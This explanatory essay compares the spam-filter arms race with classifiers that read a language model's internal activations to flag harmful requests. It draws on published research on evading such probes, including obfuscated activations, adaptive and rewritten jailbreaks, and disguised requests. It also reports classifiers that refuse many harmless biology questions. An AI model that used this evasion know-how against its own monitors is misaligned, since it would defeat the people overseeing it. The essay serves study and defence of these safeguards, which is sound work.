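# What the History of Spam Filtering Predicts for AI Refusal Detectors That Read a Model's Internal State

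## How spam filters and internal-state refusal detectors work

A spam filter is a program that sorts incoming email into messages to deliver and messages to block. Since the late 1990s, engineers have mostly built these filters by training a learning algorithm on mail that people have already sorted, so that it identifies which features go with spam. For more than twenty years, spammers have changed their messages to evade the filters, and engineers have retrained the filters in response.

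Most requests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, are harmless, but a few ask for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some companies that run these models screen for such requests with an internal-state detector, a small classifier trained on the numbers that a language model computes while it processes text. When the detector flags something, the service refuses, stops the reply or checks more closely. Spam filters face a similar sorting problem, so their history is an obvious source of predictions about these detectors. How well those predictions carry over depends partly on how similar the two kinds of system are.

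### A sum of word weights

The first filters were lists of hand-written rules. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham described spending six months writing them. One rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his good mail. The last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and each stricter version flagged more good mail. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues had already proposed learning from examples instead. They turned each message into a list of yes/no entries, most of which recorded whether a particular word was present, and used the list to compute the probability that the message was junk.

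Their method, naive Bayes, starts from the odds. Write $X$ for the list of entries and $X_i$ for the entry belonging to word $i$. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid X)}{P(\text{legit}\mid X)}=\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}\times\frac{P(X\mid\text{spam})}{P(X\mid\text{legit})}$$

Nobody can estimate the last fraction directly, because almost no exact combination of words turns up twice. The "naive" step is to assume that, within spam and within legitimate mail, each word occurs independently of the others. The fraction then splits into a product with one factor per word, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

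$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid X)}{P(\text{legit}\mid X)}=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(X_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(X_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

Each word adds a fixed amount to the total, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) therefore describes the filter as a set of feature weights and a threshold. The assumption that words occur independently is false, since words like "free" and "prize" often appear together. Sahami and colleagues acknowledged that this makes the probabilities inaccurate, but found the scores good enough for sorting mail.

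Some made-up figures show the arithmetic.

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Ratio | Weight (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 30% | 6% | 5 | +1.61 |
| prize | 8% | 0.4% | 20 | +3.00 |
| tonight | 1% | 4% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| meeting | 1% | 10% | 0.1 | −2.30 |

Suppose that half of all mail is spam, so that the first term of the sum is zero, and leave out the small terms that a full filter adds for absent words. The message "Free prize tonight" scores 1.61 + 3.00 − 1.39 = 3.22. That corresponds to odds of 25 to 1, or a 96% probability of spam. Graham blocked anything above 90%, which is a score of 2.20, so his threshold would stop it. Add the word "meeting" and the score drops to 0.92, the probability to 71%, and the message arrives. (Adding innocent words for this purpose is the good-word attack of Lowd and Meek's title.)

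Graham gives a similar example from a real spam he received, listing the fifteen words that most affected its score. "Madam" and "promotion" were strong evidence that it was spam, while "shortest" and "sorry" were evidence that it wasn't. The combined probability of spam was 0.9027, so the filter barely caught it.

The other filter Lowd and Meek tested was a maximum-entropy filter, which statisticians call logistic regression. Like naive Bayes, it adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes computes each word's weight from that word's own counts, whereas maximum-entropy training adjusts all the weights together until the totals best predict the labels. Lowd and Meek trained both filters on about half a million messages labelled by Hotmail users. When both wrongly blocked the same share of legitimate mail, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam.

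### Two kinds of error and one threshold

The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate mail that the filter blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of spam that it lets through. Lowering the threshold makes the filter block more spam and more legitimate mail, so the false-negative rate falls and the false-positive rate rises, while raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

Suppose a friend writes about winning a free prize at the school fair, and the note's other words carry no weight. The made-up filter gives the note a score of 4.61, a 99% probability of spam. Graham's threshold blocks both the note and the spam message "Free prize tonight", while the 99.9% threshold that Sahami and colleagues used, a score of 6.91, lets both through. Any threshold low enough to block the spam also blocks the friend's note, because the note scores higher. To block only the spam, the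 engineer needs different weights or other evidence.

Where to set the threshold depends on which error is worse. Early spam-filter researchers considered losing legitimate mail the worse error. Graham thought that for most users a lost legitimate message was ten times as bad as a delivered spam, and he doubled the counts of words in his good mail to bias the filter towards treating mail as legitimate. The 99.9% threshold reflects the same judgement. Lowd and Meek allowed a high false-positive rate, 10%, but they attributed part of it to Hotmail users who had mislabelled their mail or disagreed about what was spam.

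By contrast, when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, its classifiers blocked almost all biology questions because the company judged that a single serious misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in testing. To achieve this, the company mostly rewrote its rules about what counts as harmful and retrained the classifier on new examples. Such changes can make the classifier's score more accurate, so it blocks fewer harmless requests while letting through fewer harmful ones than a higher blocking threshold would. Anthropic calls these classifiers "smaller, automated AI systems" and does not specify whether they read the main model's internal state.

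### Activations and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, that builds on the lists before it. The last layer's activations determine the next token. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes activations as "used, then discarded". They hold a good deal of information about the text so far, and a detector can read some of it before the model discards them.

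The simplest way to do that is a linear probe:

$$\text{score}=w\cdot x+b$$

Here $x$ is a list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. With three made-up activations (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), weights (1.0, 0.5, 1.5) and a constant of −2, the score is 0.5 − 0.6 + 3.0 − 2 = 0.9. The standard logistic function converts that into a probability of about 71%. A real probe has thousands of weights or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

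Engineers find the weights by running labelled examples through the language model, recording the activations and fitting $w$ and $b$ to the labels. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 machine-written prompts, half seeking information about building biological weapons and half harmless. This training does not change the language model. Running the finished probe adds very little computation, since the model has to compute the activations anyway. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on every layer of a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model doing the same job.

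A request has many tokens, and the probe yields a score for each, so the detector needs some way to combine them. The plainest is to average. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the averaged probe as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}w\cdot x_j+b$$

for a request of $n$ tokens, and the detector fires when the result, converted to a probability, exceeds a threshold. Averages fail on long inputs, where a short harmful passage drowns in harmless text. Imagine 1,000 tokens of which 20 score +5 and the rest −1. The average is −0.88, and the detector stays quiet. One remedy is a running average in which each new token counts for half and everything earlier for the other half, with the detector acting on the highest value reached. In the same example that value passes 4 after three harmful tokens. The opposite danger is a single stray token with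 a high score, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues guard against it by averaging over 16 tokens at a time while they train the probe.

Probes also differ in which part of a conversation they read. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind score only the request, to detect whether it asks for help with cyberattacks. Their results guided the probes that Google has put into Gemini. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested a linear probe that reads only the last token of the request, where the activations depend on all the text before it. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* keeps reading while the model writes its reply, so the service can stop an answer partway through.

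A probe can fire without causing a refusal. Many services use a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute screens everything and passes only the suspicious items to one that needs more. Kramár and colleagues give their probe two thresholds. The system allows requests that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest, about 8% of cases in their best-known configuration, to a separate language model to decide. In a month-long trial on live conversations, the probe in Anthropic's system sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the two together marked 0.05% for refusal. Fable 5's biology classifiers hand the question to a less capable model, while its cybersecurity classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, block the model from responding.

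### The model's refusal and the detector's

When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the user usually cannot tell whether the refusal came from the language model or from a detector. In safety training, a company adjusts the model's weights until it tends to refuse harmful requests, and the model generates these refusals token by token like any other reply. A detector leaves the model unchanged and computes a score from its activations. Separate software then acts on that score, regardless of what the model was going to write.

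Cunningham and colleagues point out in their work on reusing activations that building the resistance into the model risks side effects on everything else the model does and makes later repairs harder. The company can update a detector separately from the model. Kramár and colleagues add a monitor because they assume that training a model to refuse is not reliable enough by itself.

Harm detection and refusal detection are also easy to confuse for a technical reason. A model's leaning towards refusal shows up in its activations, so a probe built to detect harm may be detecting the coming refusal instead. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares 38 ways of reading activations across 15 open models and distinguishes methods tied to the model's decision from those that are not. At the same false-alarm rate, the methods not tied to the decision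 caught no more reworded harmful prompts than the model's own refusals did. For testing, Karne concludes that a monitor adds nothing by catching a request the model would have refused anyway. All seven monitors in that study, including both probes and text classifiers, caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered.

Published refusal rates often combine a model's trained refusals with blocks by a detector. *RefusalBench* gave identical biology research prompts to 19 leading models in May 2026 and recorded refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Nearly all the strict refusals from Anthropic's service (99.8%) carried the same safety-policy code, so *RefusalBench* attributes them more to the route by which users reach the model than to its weights. The company rankings in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) also need careful reading, because the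 testers reached closed models through each developer's own service, with whatever detectors it runs, but ran open models on their own machines without any safety classifiers. A closed model's score can therefore include blocks by a detector, while an open model's score reflects only its trained refusals.

### The same formula with different inputs

A spam filter and a linear probe work in nearly the same way. Each multiplies a list of numbers by a list of weights, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The maximum-entropy filter is the most similar, since a linear probe trained in the usual way is also a logistic regression. Both spam filters and probes typically flag some harmless text because it resembles the harmful kind. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that its probes flagged between 29% and 42% of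 harmless prompts that sounded harmful, much as the made-up filter blocked the friend's note about the school fair. A threshold set on one collection of prompts also did not suit another, so a company has to measure false positives on its own traffic.

A spam filter and a probe differ in their inputs. The filter's inputs are mostly words, which the sender picks. In the made-up filter, adding "meeting" lowers the score by 2.30 whatever else the message contains. A probe's weights apply to activations, which the language model computes from all the text so far, so the same added word could raise the score of one request and lower that of another. The user can still influence the activations by choosing the text, but they are harder to steer by hand.

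Spam filters also never relied only on what the sender wrote. Sahami and colleagues added about 35 typical phrases and 20 other features to their filter, such as the sender's type of domain and the hour of arrival. The share of junk it caught rose from 94.3% to 98.3% on a test of 251 messages.

This table also pairs the parties to the contest, though the pairs are an inference and some match only loosely. The test mailbox comes from Lowd and Meek, whose more effective attacks require the spammer to have a user's access to the filter to see which trial messages it blocks.

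| Email | Language-model service | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Spammer | User seeking harmful help | A spammer needs a few buyers among millions of copies; one good answer may be enough for the user. |
| Test mailbox | Ordinary account with the service | The account that sends the trial requests may also be the one that receives the harmful answer, and the company can watch it. |
| Filter | Internal-state detector, plus any second classifier behind it | A filter scores a finished message; a detector can also score the reply while the model writes it. |
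| Lost legitimate mail | Refused harmless request | The recipient may never learn of lost mail; a refused user normally sees the refusal and can ask again. |
| Delivered spam | Harmful answer | Deleting a spam takes about a second; the harm from one answer could be very large. |
| Recipient who marks a message as spam | None | Whoever receives the harmful answer asked for it and has no reason to report it. |

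## The view that the old contest will repeat

An internal-state detector, like a spam filter, compares a score with a threshold, and the person it is supposed to stop chooses the input. On one view, these similarities are enough to predict that the contest between spammers and filters will repeat. Anyone who gains by getting past the detector will look for inputs that score below the threshold. The company will retrain the detector on the ones it notices, and the search will begin again. This argument doesn't depend on what the score measures, so replacing word counts with activations shouldn't change the outcome.

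### Filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave the argument a mathematical form by treating spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter, each with a utility to maximise. Spammers were already fooling naive Bayes filters by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Existing methods could handle data that changed over time, but they did not allow the change to depend on the filter itself.

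Write $x$ for a message and $y$ for what it really is, spam or legitimate. The spammer turns $x$ into $A(x)$, while legitimate mail stays as it is, and the filter gives the verdict $C(A(x))$. The spammer's expected utility is

$$U_A=\sum_{(x,y)}P(x,y)\,\big[\,u_A(C(A(x)),y)-W(x,A(x))\,\big]$$

Here $u_A$ is the spammer's payoff, which is high when the filter delivers a spam, and $W$ is the cost of the changes. Much of that cost is lost persuasion, since a spammer will not alter an email so far that it stops selling the product. The filter's expected utility has the same shape:

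$$U_C=\sum_{(x,y)}P(x,y)\,\Big[\,u_C(C(A(x)),y)-\sum_i V_i\,\Big]$$

The payoff $u_C$ is positive for a right verdict and negative for a wrong one, and $V_i$ is the cost of measuring feature $i$. For the words of an email that cost is close to nothing. (The same goes for a probe.)

If the filter would deliver a spam as it stands, the spammer leaves it alone. Otherwise the spammer needs the cheapest set of changes $S$ that closes the gap between the score and the threshold. If change $i$ costs $W_i$ and lowers the score by $\Delta_i$, the problem is

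$$\min_S\ \sum_{i\in S}W_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in S}\Delta_i\ \ge\ \text{score}(x)-\text{threshold}$$

The spammer makes the changes only if their total cost is less than the gain from delivery.

The made-up filter from the previous section gave "Free prize tonight" a score of 3.22 against a threshold of 2.20, so the gap is 1.02. Suppose the spammer can add any of three words, with these invented figures:

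| Added word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Lowers the score by | Cost to the spammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 1% | 10% | 2.30 | 2.0 |
| agenda | 2% | 4% | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| regards | 20% | 30% | 0.41 | 0.3 |

Adding "meeting" alone would get the message through, at a cost of 2. Adding "agenda" and "regards" costs only 0.8 and lowers the score by 1.10 to 2.12, which is also enough to get the message through. This is the lowest-cost disguise, so a spammer who gains less than 0.8 from a delivered message has no reason to disguise it.

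Choosing among thousands of candidate words is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly, but rounding the weights makes it manageable. In Dalvi and colleagues' experiments, the computation took less than 5 milliseconds per email when every word carried the same penalty, and about half a second when longer words carried a larger one.

The engineer's best reply is a filter that works backwards. Ordinary naive Bayes estimates how often spammers write a given message. The new filter estimates how often they send it, by adding up all the originals that the spammer would have turned into it:

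$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x\,:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

The disguised message is "Free prize tonight agenda regards". By the table, only 0.4% of spam (2% of 20%) would contain both "agenda" and "regards" by chance. But the spammer adds whichever word is missing, so every "Free prize tonight" message now contains both. This is 250 times the rate the ordinary filter uses. Correcting the rate raises the odds that the message is spam from about 8 to 1 to about 2,100 to 1, so the new filter blocks it.

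The formula also implies that if delivery is worth more than 0.8, no spammer in the model sends a plain "Free prize tonight", so the new filter classifies a plain copy as legitimate and delivers it. This prevents some legitimate messages from being blocked, but it would also let through spam from a real spammer who changed nothing.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both strategies on two collections of email. The larger one, Ling-Spam, held 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. The simulated spammer gained 20 points for each delivered spam and lost 1 for each added word, so it could add up to twenty words per message without a net loss. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spams when they were unaltered and missed all 481 when the spammer added words. The filter that worked backwards missed 93. It also blocked no legitimate messages, compared with two for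 the ordinary filter. The results changed little when the spammer lost points per character instead of per word. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spams and the new one missed 164.

In these runs, blocking a legitimate message counted ten times as heavily as missing a spam message. When it counted a thousand times as heavily, both filters missed more spam, but the pattern was the same. The ordinary filter's misses rose from 165 to 481, while the new filter missed 164.

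### What each player has to know

In the model, both players have full knowledge. The spammer knows every weight in the filter, and the filter's designer knows how much the spammer loses by each change to a message and gains from each delivered spam. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that this is unlikely in practice, but thought that each side could usually make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption about the attacker "unrealistic". Real spammers have to learn about a filter from prior knowledge, observation and experiments. Lowd and Meek therefore turned to adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE), which means learning just enough through queries to find a message that gets past the filter with little loss to the spammer.

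Their objection weakens both numbers. A spammer who can't see the weights may not get all 481 spams delivered. The 93 also depends on knowledge, because the new filter faced a simulated spammer who behaved exactly as its formula assumed. An AI company is in a worse position, because even if it knows its own detector perfectly, it can only guess what a harmful answer is worth to the user asking for it, or how much trouble that user will take. So the objection does little to weaken the prediction that attackers will get through. It mostly makes that prediction less precise and the counter-strategy somewhat less reassuring.

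The main model also gives each player a single move. In a further experiment, the players took turns, and the spammer studied the latest filter's verdicts before each new attack. When the spammer could only add words, the contest never settled, and the filter's utility alternated between two values. The innocent words the spammer added in one round became common in spam, so the next filter stopped treating them as innocent. The spammer then dropped them, a later filter treated them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them. The backwards-working filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but Dalvi and colleagues still expected that such filters would always need regular human intervention.

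### The same discovery twice

The spam filters of 2004 were simple, but the history in Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2018) mostly shows that more complex classifiers could be fooled too. Many researchers date the study of attacks on learned classifiers to 2014, when a group working on image recognition reported that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network misname the object in it. Biggio and Roli put the start ten years earlier, with Dalvi and colleagues and with Lowd and Meek, and argue that neural-network researchers rediscovered much of what security researchers already knew. For example, Biggio and Roli consider adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on simulated attacks, not very different from Dalvi and colleagues' counter-strategy.

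The closest parallel to the present question is the detection of malicious PDF files. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov built a detector with a nonlinear classifier, one that does more than add up weights. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the malicious files past it. They had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the classifier was robust because it hid the real features behind a complicated transformation that an attacker would struggle to invert. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one. Also in 2013, Biggio and other colleagues published an attack that doesn't need to invert the transformation because it follows the gradient, the direction in which a classifier's score changes fastest. Šrndić and Laskov used this attack in 2014 to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

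An internal-state detector also sits behind a complicated transformation, the language model. Biggio and Roli wrote before AI companies used such detectors, so the comparison is an inference, but they describe a similar system. A humanoid robot called iCub recognised 28 kinds of object by passing the numbers from a network's second-to-last layer to a separate classifier, much as a service passes activations to a probe. Researchers altered a picture of laundry detergent until the classifier labelled it a cup. They also tried a defence that rejected any input whose numbers lay far from those of the training examples. It worked only against small alterations, because larger ones made the layer's numbers look just like those of the wrong object, even though the picture still did not resemble it. However, the researchers could adjust every pixel slightly and compute the effect, whereas a chatbot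 user has to choose whole words and cannot see the activations.

Biggio and Roli conclude from this that when a classifier withstands an attack designed for something else, the test shows very little about how it would do against an attack designed for it.

### Detectors on language models

Many developers of language-model safeguards have tested them only against attacks that weren't adapted to defeat them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of twelve recent defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the rates originally reported were near zero for the majority. The twelve included several kinds of safeguard, so the result concerns defences in general. The best-known early result for detectors that read activations comes from *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey,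 Serrano and colleagues, 2024), which found that attackers could often make a model behave harmfully while the detector classified its activations as harmless. On a complex coding task, however, obfuscating the activations made the model's work worse.

Developers of these detectors largely accept this view. When Cunningham and colleagues first proposed reusing activations to detect jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent), they tested their probes on attacks aimed at other classifiers. They warned that probes might do relatively worse when attacked directly, partly because a probe is built into the model that the attacker is already manipulating. A cascade adds another risk, because an attacker who gets past the first detector, which uses less compute, never reaches the stronger one.

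Google DeepMind's evidence is more direct. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and they cite the argument that doing so may be impossible. In part of their test, they compared how well two classifiers spotted requests for help with cyberattacks: the probe they selected for further study and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model used as a text classifier.

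| Prompts | Missed by the selected probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests with already published jailbreaks applied | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Harmful requests newly rewritten by another model (automated red-teaming) | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe did better than the text classifier on jailbreaks that were already public but much worse on newly written ones, although it was trained on neither. A developer who had not tested it on new jailbreaks would have greatly overestimated how well it works.

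The 42% miss rate measures how the probe handles unfamiliar wording. Kramár and colleagues call the rewritten prompts adaptive, but the rewriting model produced each one in a single attempt, with no feedback from the probe. They had also tried a more elaborate version that learned from its failures, and found it not significantly better. A person working against that particular probe might or might not do better. The probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash also weren't compared at equal strictness, since the text classifier flagged 14% of harmless cybersecurity questions and the probe about 7%. Another of their probes missed only 14% of the rewritten prompts, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A different way of combining token scores reduced the selected design's misses to 23%, so a miss rate of 42% isn't inherent in reading activations.

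Later work in 2026 fits this pattern. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports that its probe on a Llama model caught every attack of two kinds but only 65% of those designed with the probe in mind. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes a detector that reads the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. An adaptive attack made this detector and every rival in the comparison less accurate. Adding examples of successful evasion to the detector's reference set helped, even after the researchers optimised the attack again, but the researchers offer no guarantee against attacks they haven't seen. Dalvi and colleagues' counter-strategy left spam filtering in roughly the same position.

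Spammers misspelt words to get past filters, and misspellings may also disrupt probes. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that an ordinary typo causes a large shift in the activations at the misspelt token, and that the shift fades quickly over the tokens that follow. An honest user's typo could therefore throw off a probe that reads a single position. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers used probes to train models towards less harmful answers, and the models held up well under two standard attacks. The researchers say this cannot establish security, because neither attack took the probes into account.

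### The price of getting through

All of this makes it very likely that somebody can evade any given internal-state detector. How many people will do so depends partly on whether they find it worthwhile. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the spammer sends a message unaltered if disguising it would cost more than the gain from delivery. The filter missed all 481 spams in a simulation that let the spammer add up to twenty words. With a lower limit, some of those messages might have stayed blocked.

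A defender can raise the cost of evasion by making the filter stricter. Anthropic acknowledges that users can sometimes trick the classifiers on its Fable 5 model, and deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The equivalent in the made-up filter is to lower the threshold. Lowering it from 2.20 to 1.50 widens the gap for "Free prize tonight" from 1.02 to 1.72. Adding "agenda" and "regards" no longer closes the gap, so the spammer has to use "meeting", and the minimum cost of a disguise rises from 0.8 to 2. Evasion is still possible, but a spammer who gains 1.5 from a delivered message now gives up. The lower threshold also produces more false positives.

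Most research on evasion doesn't measure the attacker's costs. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with large computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. Biggio and Roli point out that real attackers may not have the aims that game-theoretic models assume, and suggest checking the models against real attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues' tests of their *Constitutional Classifiers++* system provide one of the few figures for attackers' effort. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the system, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one prompting strategy that would reliably draw out detailed answers to all the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions in the test. More hours might have produced one, and narrower successes may matter as well. Still, 1,700 hours without finding a universal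 jailbreak is far more effort than adding a handful of words.

Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks in cybersecurity also takes effort into account. It has four measures: what the attacker gains, how many tasks the gain covers, how much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. On the last measure, a technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero, while one that is already public gets the top score. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore move it from the bottom of that measure to the top, even if the detector hasn't changed.

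## The view that reading internal state changes the contest

There is a good argument that it matters what a detector's score measures, although the prediction that the spam contest will repeat assumes otherwise. A spam filter processes a message differently from the way its recipient reads it, and a spammer can exploit any difference between the two. An internal-state detector takes its input from the computation the language model uses to interpret the user's request. A disguise that hides the request from the detector may therefore also prevent the model from interpreting it correctly, and then the user gets no useful answer.

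### The model has to understand the request

The made-up filter delivered "Free prize tonight agenda regards" because the last two words lowered its score. A person who opens the message sees the offer of a free prize and ignores the two stray words after it. Misspellings have a similar effect, since people still understand them but a filter that counts words may have no record of that spelling. The spammer needs to get the offer past the filter and still have the recipient notice it, which is easy because changes that confuse the filter need not confuse the recipient.

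A separate text classifier that guards a language model can have the same weakness. It is often smaller than the model it guards, to save computing time, so it may miss a disguised request that the main model easily understands.

A probe gives an attacker fewer ways to disguise a request. The model can't answer a question usefully without working out what is being asked, and it does that in the same activations the probe reads. A successful disguise has to let the model understand the request while keeping the probe's score low. Anthropic makes this argument more briefly in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, saying that an attacker can trick the model's final output but that its internal representations are "much harder" to manipulate. Anthropic doesn't mention spam there, so the comparison with a spam filter and an email's recipient is an inference.

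But this argument shows only that evidence of the request must be somewhere in the activations, not that a given probe will pick it up. A linear probe computes a single weighted sum of the activations. Suppose that a model has only two activations and that the probe's weights are 1 and 0. A plainly worded harmful request produces the activations (3, 0) and scores 3, while a disguised version produces (0, 3) and scores 0. The model's later layers can use the second number as easily as the first, so the model can answer both requests. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, which gives a disguised request many more ways to score low. Bailey and colleagues' attacks show that such evasion is possible. An engineer could retrain the probe to give weight to the second number as well, but attackers could then look for a disguise that the new probe misses, as spammers did when filters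 were updated.

The model can also answer a request without representing everything the user intends. A spam message has to mention the product, but someone planning a cyberattack can ask for ordinary pieces of code without mentioning the attack. If the pieces are ordinary, the activations may contain nothing that reveals the plan.

If the argument is right, detection should improve as models improve, because a more capable model infers more about what a user wants. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) reports a similar result for a different method. After each reply, Anthropic's software adds a short instruction telling the model to assess the safety of the conversation. These assessments improve as the models do. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of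 the high-priority ones. Spam filters never had this advantage, because a filter did not improve when recipients became better readers.

However, the model writes its assessment in words, so this is not a test of probes. It also writes the assessment only after replying, which is too late to stop the reply. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

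Spammers can often disguise a message by adding a few stray words, which hardly weaken the offer. But disguising a request to a language model gives the model extra work and makes its answers worse.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues measured how disguise affects a model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry and physics. Its score fell to 32.3% under one kind of disguise and 49% under another, both of the sort that had worked against Anthropic's earlier classifiers.

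Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%. One disguise removed about 85% of the model's lead over that score, and the other removed about half. Someone who wants a long set of instructions could fare even worse, because one wrong step can ruin the whole procedure and a novice may not be able to tell which step is wrong.

These results are weaker evidence for probes than they appear. The disguises were aimed at text classifiers, so an attacker would face this penalty whether or not the service read the model's activations. Nobody has shown in this test that evading a probe carries a larger penalty. Bailey and colleagues' finding that obfuscated activations made a model worse at a complex coding task is closer to such evidence, but it covers one kind of task.

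The difference between 32.3% and 49% shows that some disguises reduce the model's ability much less than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find new ones that preserve more of it. A more capable model might also lose less under the same disguise. If so, progress in AI would help the attacker here, even as it improves the detector.

### Anthropic's text classifiers

The fullest evidence on how well a probe withstands determined attackers comes from a series of safeguards that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. The first generation, described by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had no probe. It used two text classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output, both trained on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may and may not help with. The output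 classifier ran while the model was writing, so it could stop a reply partway through. The input classifier also helped catch attempts to evade the output classifier.

An early prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack, but Anthropic acknowledged that it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. With the first generation of classifiers in place, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, and computation rose by 23.7%. Participants in a public bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

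The two classifiers' main weakness was that each read only one side of the conversation. A reply can look harmless to a reader who doesn't know what the user asked. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. It is still a text classifier, but it has more of the main model's context. Some disguised requests also become easier to recognise once the model starts to answer them.

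Reading both sides of the exchange required a larger output classifier, which increased the compute used by the safeguards by half. To reduce that compute, the researchers built a cascade of two text classifiers. The first was about a third the size of the second and passed roughly 10% of traffic on to it. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier.

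### The probe in the production system

In the final version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe replaces the first text classifier. It joins the activations from every layer of the model into one long list, $x_t$, for each token $t$. It then computes the usual weighted sum, and the 16-token average used in training is

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\left(w\cdot x_{t-k}+b\right)$$

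When the probe is in use, a running average replaces this one, because the software then needs to store only one number between tokens.

Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Imagine two exchanges with the same harmless opening, one of which later turns harmful. Standard training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm all through the opening, because the same text appears once with each label. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues gave each position in the exchange a weight that depends on the probe's own score:

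$$v_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

They multiply the training penalty at each position by $v_t$ and add up the results. This made-up exchange has three positions, and the penalties come from the standard formula for training a classifier.

| Position | Probe's score | Weight | Penalty if the exchange is harmful | Penalty if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | −4 | 0.1% | 4.02 | 0.02 |
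| Middle | −2 | 0.7% | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| End | +3 | 99.2% | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Plain average | | | 2.06 | 1.06 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.07 | 3.03 |

If the exchange turns harmful only at the end, the probe has worked correctly. A plain average would penalise it by 2.06, pushing it to raise the alarm during the harmless opening, whereas the weighted penalty is 0.07. If the whole exchange is harmless, the +3 is a false alarm, and the weighting nearly triples the penalty for it. The larger penalty suits a system that reads the reply as the model writes it, where one alarm can stop everything that follows.

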